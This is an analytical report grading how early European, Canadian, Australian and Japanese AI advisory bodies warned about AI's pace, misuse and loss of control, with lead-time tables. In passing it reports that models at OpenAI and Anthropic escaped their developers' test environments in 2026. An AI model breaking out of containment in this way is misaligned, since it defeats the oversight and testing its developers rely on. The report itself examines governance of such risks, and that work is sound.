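France's national ethics committee, founded in 1983 to advise on medicine and the life sciences, began sponsoring a separate pilot committee on digital ethics at the end of 2019. In February 2023 the digital minister asked the pilot committee about generative AI, and it completed its opinion at the end of June.

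The committee issued its opinion four months after the minister asked for it, which is fast for an ethics committee. But the minister had waited nearly three months after ChatGPT's release to ask, so the opinion came seven months after the release. Its concern about manipulation is at least a mention of misuse, though a late one. The government's clearest response was to replace its pilot committee with a permanent advisory committee on digital ethics in 2024.

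### The joint statement of November 2026

The EGE returned to AI on 16 November 2026 in a joint statement with the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, a small panel of scientists that also advises the Commission. The Commission's announcement described the joint statement as an unusual step, according to *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a commentary by the American non-profit DG Humana.

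The 2026 advice differs from the 2018 advice in four main ways.

| Subject | EGE, March 2018 | Joint statement, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | People must stay morally responsible | Highly autonomous or hard-to-reverse uses need stronger testing, oversight and safeguards |
| Knowledge held by companies | Noted as a development | Europe must be able to evaluate AI independently of the companies |
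| Law | Look for a common framework | Enforce the AI Act and do not weaken it |
| Pace | Rules are falling behind | Slow down or speed up according to risk |

The advisers had also stopped objecting to the vocabulary. They opened by describing AI systems as "increasingly capable, operationally autonomous, and pervasive", without the earlier quotation marks.

The most useful addition is a test of reversibility. In 2018 the group treated all advanced AI much alike. According to the Ethics Advice Mechanism, the two groups argued in 2026 that lower-risk uses could move faster, while uses that are hard to undo should wait for better safeguards. Officials can apply that test without first settling how intelligent a model is. The groups also asked for incident reporting and for learning from near misses, close to what NAIAC recommended in 2023.

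They were vaguer about human oversight. DG Humana gives the invented example of a housing clerk who may overrule an AI's ranking of applicants but has forty minutes to review two hundred names. With twelve seconds for each, her approval would mean very little. An engineer who supervises hundreds of AI agents has the same problem. A requirement for human oversight is weak unless it specifies how much time and information the overseer gets.

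Given the timing, the summer's incidents are the most likely reason the advisers acted. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed theirs in July, and the advisers' request for lessons from failures and near misses fits them well. But the Commission's president had already called for slowing the most advanced models two months earlier, Euronews reported, so the advisers were partly giving reasons for a position she had taken. They may also have wanted to defend the AI Act, since they urged the EU to stay vigilant "in the face of external pressures".

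Both groups had recently examined particular uses of AI. Ellemers, Izdebski and colleagues wrote the six-page *Framing the risks and opportunities of AI uses in crisis management* for the chief scientific advisers in December 2025. The EGE's statement of 8 September 2026, described in *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026), dealt with combining AI and brain data. It came out seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, but the group must have chosen the subject well before that.

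The joint statement, a recommendation on loss of control, came 42 months after the extinction statement. Even measured from the July 2026 disclosures, the most lenient starting point, it was four months late.

### The European scores

| Body and date | Risk | Grade | Lead time (months) | Government response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGE, March 2018 | Pace | Recommendation, read generously | +26 | Commission appointed expert group three months later |
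| Same | Misuse | Mention | +56 | None clearly tied to it |
| Same | Loss of control | Borderline mention | +62 | None clearly tied to it |
| Expert group, draft of December 2018 | Loss of control | Specific warning, never agreed | +53 | None; removed before delivery |
| Same | Misuse | Specific warning (AI that passes for human) | +47 | Later EU rules on telling people that they are dealing with AI |
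| Expert group, April 2019 | Loss of control | Mention, in a footnote | +49 | None known |
| Dutch council, November 2021 | Pace | Recommendation, read generously | −18 | Cabinet replied after eleven months |
| Same | Loss of control | Mention, set aside | +18 | None known |
| German Ethics Council, March 2023 | Misuse | Mention | −4 | No duty to reply |
| Same | Loss of control | No clear warning | – | – |
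| French pilot committee, June 2023 | Misuse | Mention | −7 | Permanent committee in 2024 |
| EGE and chief scientific advisers, November 2026 | Loss of control | Recommendation | −42 | Too early to tell |

The large positive numbers at the top overstate the EGE's foresight. Its 2018 statement covered so many subjects that it was bound to touch on most later problems, and a minister reading it then would not have known which to prepare for first.

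### Generalists and AI-only councils

Permanent generalist councils were a little better than AI-only ones at raising a risk early, but no better at describing it. The European Group on Ethics and the Dutch council both mentioned loss of control before the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. Britain's AI Council did not, and the US National AI Advisory Committee gave its first clear warning afterwards. However, the closest description of the problem came from the EU's High-Level Expert Group, which worked only on AI. JASON, a generalist body that advises the US government, dismissed the danger in 2017.

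Generalist councils probably benefit from their broad brief. Nobody had asked the EGE to promote AI, whereas the AI Council's first task was to improve the technology's image. A council that covers many subjects also has less at stake if it is wrong about one of them, so its members have less reason to defend a technology's prospects. However, it has less attention to give to AI. In the two and a half years to November 2026, the EGE's published advice also covered authoritarian populism, reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, the green transition and the value of nature.

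Permanent staff helped less than one might expect. The Dutch and German councils each had the time and help to write a long, careful report, and both reports remain useful on public administration. But policy researchers, lawyers and philosophers have no particular reason to notice a new model's abilities, and they can miss a change in what models can do while working on a study for more than two years. France's specialised committee answered a narrower question in about a seventh of the time the German council took.

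In 2026 the specialists on the AI Act panel also responded first. They met about the incidents eleven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, and the generalists published their joint statement almost six weeks after that meeting. But anyone can read and criticise the statement, while the panel's main known contribution was a set of questions for the AI Office.

The generalist bodies clearly last longer. The expert group finished its work in 2020, so it could not revisit its footnote when ChatGPT made the subject urgent. The EGE still existed and could replace its 2018 advice. These comparisons rest on only a handful of bodies, though, and the councils that have lasted for decades are a biased sample because they exclude any that governments closed.

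The EU's scientific panel on AI has technical knowledge and a route to company evidence, while the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE) can choose its own subjects and publish its views. If the panel routinely briefed the EGE after each major incident, with company secrets removed, the EGE would get current facts several weeks sooner. Panel members would gain a public body that could press questions the AI Office prefers to handle in private.

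## The record in Canada, Australia and Asia

Canada's Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence first discussed the dangers of advanced AI on the record in April 2023, and Japan's AI Strategy Council did so a month later. Both saw that people could misuse language models, but neither warned in those discussions that people might lose control of AI. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chaired Canada's council, gave that warning, but he was speaking for himself.

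The lead times below use the same three reference dates as those for the other countries. The record of Australia's temporary expert group of 2024 is too thin to grade. Singapore's advisory council on the ethical use of AI and China's expert committee on AI governance also have no scores, because evidence of what they advised is lacking. This does not mean that they were late.

### Canada's advisory council

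The council dates from 2019 and advises on building Canada's strengths in AI, according to ISED, the federal innovation department that hosts it. The Government of Canada's published summaries start in November 2021 and miss the whole period around the GPT-3 paper, so outsiders can't tell when members discussed the paper, if they did.

In February 2022, while discussing its renewed mandate, the Canadian council talked about health, climate change, and the use and purchase of AI. On 23 September 2022, four days before a meeting of Britain's AI Council that did not cover language models, the Canadian members spent 90 minutes on the rules for automated decisions in federal departments. They doubted whether it was realistic for a person to make every final decision, since the checking might cancel out the time saved and still not reduce the risk. That doubt applies even more to today's AI agents.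 In February 2023, eleven weeks after ChatGPT's release, members discussed a draft AI law, which they thought paid too little attention to misuse. Chatbots first appear in the meeting summaries in April 2023.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, changed the council's agenda with an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. On 14 April the innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, told the council he wanted to respond effectively to such concerns. Members told him that AI had crossed a threshold and was becoming hard to tell from a human, that people could use it to destabilise democracies, and that regulation had to speed up. They suggested watermarking as one measure. These count as recommendations on pace, 35 months after the GPT-3 paper, and on misuse, five months after ChatGPT's release.

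At the same meeting, the council heard a complaint that the letter made AI look bad. Bengio had signed the letter, but the summaries rarely name speakers, so outsiders cannot tell whether he defended it.

He also signed the extinction statement of 30 May. The council next met on 29 June to comment on guidance for public servants who use generative AI. The statement does not appear in the meeting summary. But members became more precise about misuse, asking whether people could use language models to target individuals in influential roles.

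The council came closest to discussing loss of control on 24 November 2023, three weeks after Britain's AI Safety Summit. Members asked for more investment in safety research, "best-in-class evaluations" and incentives for companies to show their systems were safe. The summary doesn't identify the danger that concerned them, so this is only a borderline mention, and it came six months late. The deputy minister closed by recommending that the council return to these issues. The next published summary, from June 2025, 19 months later, covers AI adoption in the public service and Canada's plans for the G7.

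An official chaired all eight meetings from March 2022 to November 2023, although the council had co-chairs. Members spent most of the time on officials' drafts and plans, and they were often good at this. In September 2023, for example, they proposed adding incident reporting to a draft code of conduct for generative AI, 34 months before OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test. But an agenda made up of officials' drafts leaves little time for dangers that officials have not yet written about.

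The government launched the voluntary code later in 2023, and 46 organisations had signed it by March 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence* (2025). In November 2024, a year after the council's advice on safety research, the government opened the Canadian AI Safety Institute with C$50 million over five years, according to ISED's *Question Period Note* (2025). The council deserves little credit for the institute, because Champagne had said during the British summit, before the council discussed the subject, that he was considering such a body.

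### Bengio and the safety group

The day after the summit, Bengio told The Logic, a Canadian business news site, that he supported a national safety institute, and he repeated his call for licensing advanced models. Three weeks later, the council made a much milder request, for "incentives." Bengio also led the international safety report, whose first full edition warned that rapid advances were adding to AI's risks (The Logic, *Major report warns that rapid AI advances are upping the tech's risks*).

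These warnings came from Bengio, not the council, but the council plainly had the knowledge because he was its co-chair. Either the agenda didn't allow time for them or his colleagues didn't share his concerns, and the summaries don't show which.

In February 2025 the government created a separate body for AI safety, the Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group, with Bengio as chair. At about the same time it rebuilt the main council around industry, adding executives from the AI companies Cohere and AltaML and the retailer Canadian Tire, according to The Logic. Separating the two spares the safety group from bargaining over its wording with people whose main interest is adoption, but it also gives the main council even less reason to discuss safety.

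The group's ten members know frontier AI better than the members of almost any other national advisory body. ISED's *Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group* lists David Duvenaud, who spent 18 months at Anthropic leading its alignment evaluations team, and Jeff Clune, a former OpenAI research manager who advises DeepMind. Another member, Joelle Pineau, ran a research division at Meta when the group began. Members serve two-year terms, renewable once, and are supposed to meet every six to eight weeks, roughly twice as often as Britain's AI Council did. The minutes must record any recusal.

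The terms of reference are much weaker on publication. The department must approve any report before it is released, and the secretariat writes summaries that "could be published". As of June 2026, the group's page carried no summaries or reports, although the group would have met about nine to eleven times by then if it had kept to its schedule.

The group's score is therefore unknown on all three risks. Some of its advice may have reached the safety institute, whose priorities the group is supposed to discuss. The institute has started 13 government-directed projects, including at least one on the risks of autonomous agents. If the group asked for that work in 2025, it was ahead of the 2026 escapes, and the department could prove this by publishing the minutes of one meeting.

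### Who advises Ottawa in 2026

In September 2025 the government also set up a temporary AI Strategy Task Force. Law professor Teresa Scassa pointed out that only three of its more than two dozen members had been asked to work on safe AI and public trust, Darpan Magazine reported. The resulting strategy, AI for All, came out in June 2026. When Prime Minister Mark Carney launched it, his office stressed that Canada was among the slowest countries to adopt AI at scale (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026).

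Carney added a National Council on Artificial Intelligence on 2 October 2026, ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Its 13 members are to advise on AI adoption, "national champions", computing infrastructure and making AI safer, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They include Bengio and Gillian Hadfield, who works on AI alignment and governance. Other members include Sanja Fidler, who runs an AI company, and Jordan Jacobs, whose venture capital firm was an early investor in Cohere (Hemmadi, 2026, *Carney picks big-name researchers and investors for new AI advisory council*).

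Carney will help set the council's agenda, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role' in new AI advisory* (2026), which counts at least four AI advisory councils under the Liberal government. His involvement should get the council's advice read, but it also gives him a chance to block warnings he would rather not hear. A small team in the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister, will support the members.

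ISED says the new council complements the two older bodies and does not replace them. Bengio sits on all three. He is an obvious choice for each, but if all three bodies give ministers the same warning about frontier AI, the warnings may all reflect his judgment. Ministers would learn more if the safety group published its reasoning and the other two bodies said where they disagreed.

### Australia's temporary expert group

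Australia's Artificial Intelligence Expert Group first met on 2 February 2024 and had until 30 June, about 21 weeks, to do its work. According to the Australian Government, it was asked to advise on testing, transparency and accountability for AI in "legitimate, but high-risk settings". In the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *New artificial intelligence expert group*, the industry minister, Ed Husic, said the group's mix of skills would help shape mandatory guardrails.

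About half of the twelve members worked mainly on law or governance. Others had technical backgrounds, such as the AI researchers Toby Walsh and Simon Lucey. Bronwyn Fox, chief scientist of the national research agency CSIRO, also represented Australia on the panel overseeing the international report that Bengio led, so at least one member was following frontier risks closely.

The group's brief made such risks a side issue. Rules for high-risk settings suit an AI that screens job applicants or reads medical scans. They are less suited to a general-purpose model that breaks out of its developer's test environment, because no one has yet deployed it in a setting.

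No dated advice from the group itself has turned up, so its score is "unknown". The government later moved away from mandatory guardrails. The permanent body that was meant to follow the group never started work, so no successor can trace what happened to any advice the twelve members gave officials in those 21 weeks.

### Japan's AI Strategy Council

Japan's council moved much faster. The government formed it by reorganising an older council, according to the Japan Science and Technology Agency's *Government's first AI Strategy Council meeting* (2023). The new council's eight members were four academics, a lawyer and the heads of three companies, and Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo chaired it.

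Japan's AI Strategy Council (AI戦略会議) first met on 11 May 2023, for forty minutes, with Prime Minister Fumio Kishida attending. On 26 May its members discussed a draft with ministers for an hour, worked on the wording by themselves for another two, and agreed the text that night, four days before extinction risk from AI became worldwide news. The council published the text as *AIに関する暫定的な論点整理* (2023), a "tentative summary" of the issues.

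The council listed seven concerns: leaks of private information, crime, disinformation, cyberattacks, schooling, copyright and unemployment. On crime, it warned that an ordinary person could get instructions for making weapons or drugs more easily from a chatbot than from a search engine. On cyberattacks, it warned that generative AI combined with other tools might plan attacks on people and companies or impersonate a human. It asked the government to consider collecting examples of AI-assisted attacks and alerting the public. This recommendation on misuse came six months after ChatGPT's release and was about as specific as the British council's memo.

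The AI Strategic Council's *Tentative Summary of AI Issues* contains nothing on loss of control and mentions the open letter on pausing AI only in an annex about debates abroad. At the council's first meeting, one member described a World Economic Forum event at which some people wanted a safety procedure before release, like the approval of a new drug, according to the minutes from AI戦略会議 (2023). The final text includes only a weaker version of this idea, and its official English version suggests using third-party certification and auditing as references when revising guidelines.

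The members focused on catching up. They described the cartoon robots Doraemon and Astro Boy as an intangible asset, because the Japanese public already imagined people and robots living together. Like the British council, they treated not using AI as a risk in itself. They also argued that a country with no part in building models would struggle to understand the technical dangers. This argument has some merit, though the British institute has since learned a great deal by testing models that other people built. The paper also called for state support for computing resources. That may well have been right, but one of the three company heads ran Sakura Internet, a cloud provider, and so had a stake in the recommendation.

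The paper warned that progress would continue for a long time and that government should be ready for the unexpected. This counts as a mention of pace, and it came 36 months after the GPT-3 paper. The minutes of the second meeting, also published by AI戦略会議 (2023), record two more specific remarks. One was that AI would come to control actions and take on longer and bigger tasks, which fairly describes the agents that followed. The other was that the government should keep a standing body that could meet quickly whenever a new risk appeared.

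Japanese advisers may have raised misuse earlier than the date recorded for them. According to the 2023 paper, the group behind the government's AI principles of March 2019 had discussed fraud with synthetic images and voices. If the group's minutes confirm this, it discussed misuse at least 44 months before ChatGPT's release. A search for early discussion of loss of control could start with the draft guidelines on AI research that the communications ministry issued in July 2017, which the American think tank CSIS (2025) includes in its timeline.

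The government's response is unusually easy to follow. Kishida promised at the first meeting to reflect the council's work in national strategy and international rules. By 1 June the government had drafted an innovation strategy that called for promoting generative AI while dealing with risks such as leaks and copyright infringement, according to The Japan News' *Japan to promote use of generative AI while addressing risks* (2023). In April 2024, eleven months after the paper, two ministries published guidelines for businesses. *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について* (飯野, 2024), a set of slides by an industry ministry official, traces the guidelines to the council's call for "guardrails".

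The AI Institutional Study Group, under the AI Strategic Council, then considered legislation. Its draft *Interim Report* of December 2024 listed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the possible misuses of AI. It included a section on government investigation of serious incidents, 19 months before the disclosures of July 2026. It also cited a survey in which 77% of respondents in Japan thought AI needed regulation. But the study group left the use of AI in national security to the security ministries, whose advice is less likely to be public.

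### The scores

| Body and date | Risk | Grade | Lead time (months) | Government response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's council, April 2023 | Pace | Recommendation | −35 | None clearly tied to it |
| Same | Misuse | Recommendation | −5 | Voluntary code later in 2023 |
| Canada's council, November 2023 | Loss of control | Borderline mention | −6 | Safety institute a year later, already under consideration |
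| Canada's safety group, from February 2025 | All three | Unknown | Unknown | – |
| Australia's expert group, February to June 2024 | All three | Unknown | Unknown | Moved away from mandatory guardrails |
| Japan's council, May 2023 | Pace | Mention | −36 | None clearly tied to it |
| Same | Misuse | Recommendation | −6 | Business guidelines after eleven months |
| Same | Loss of control | None found in its first paper | Paper came four days before the reference date | – |

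The Canadian council's score on loss of control would rise from −6 to 0 if Bengio's signature on the extinction statement counted as the council's own. Japan's council has no comparable gap on record between a member's position and its own, because its minutes give opinions without names.
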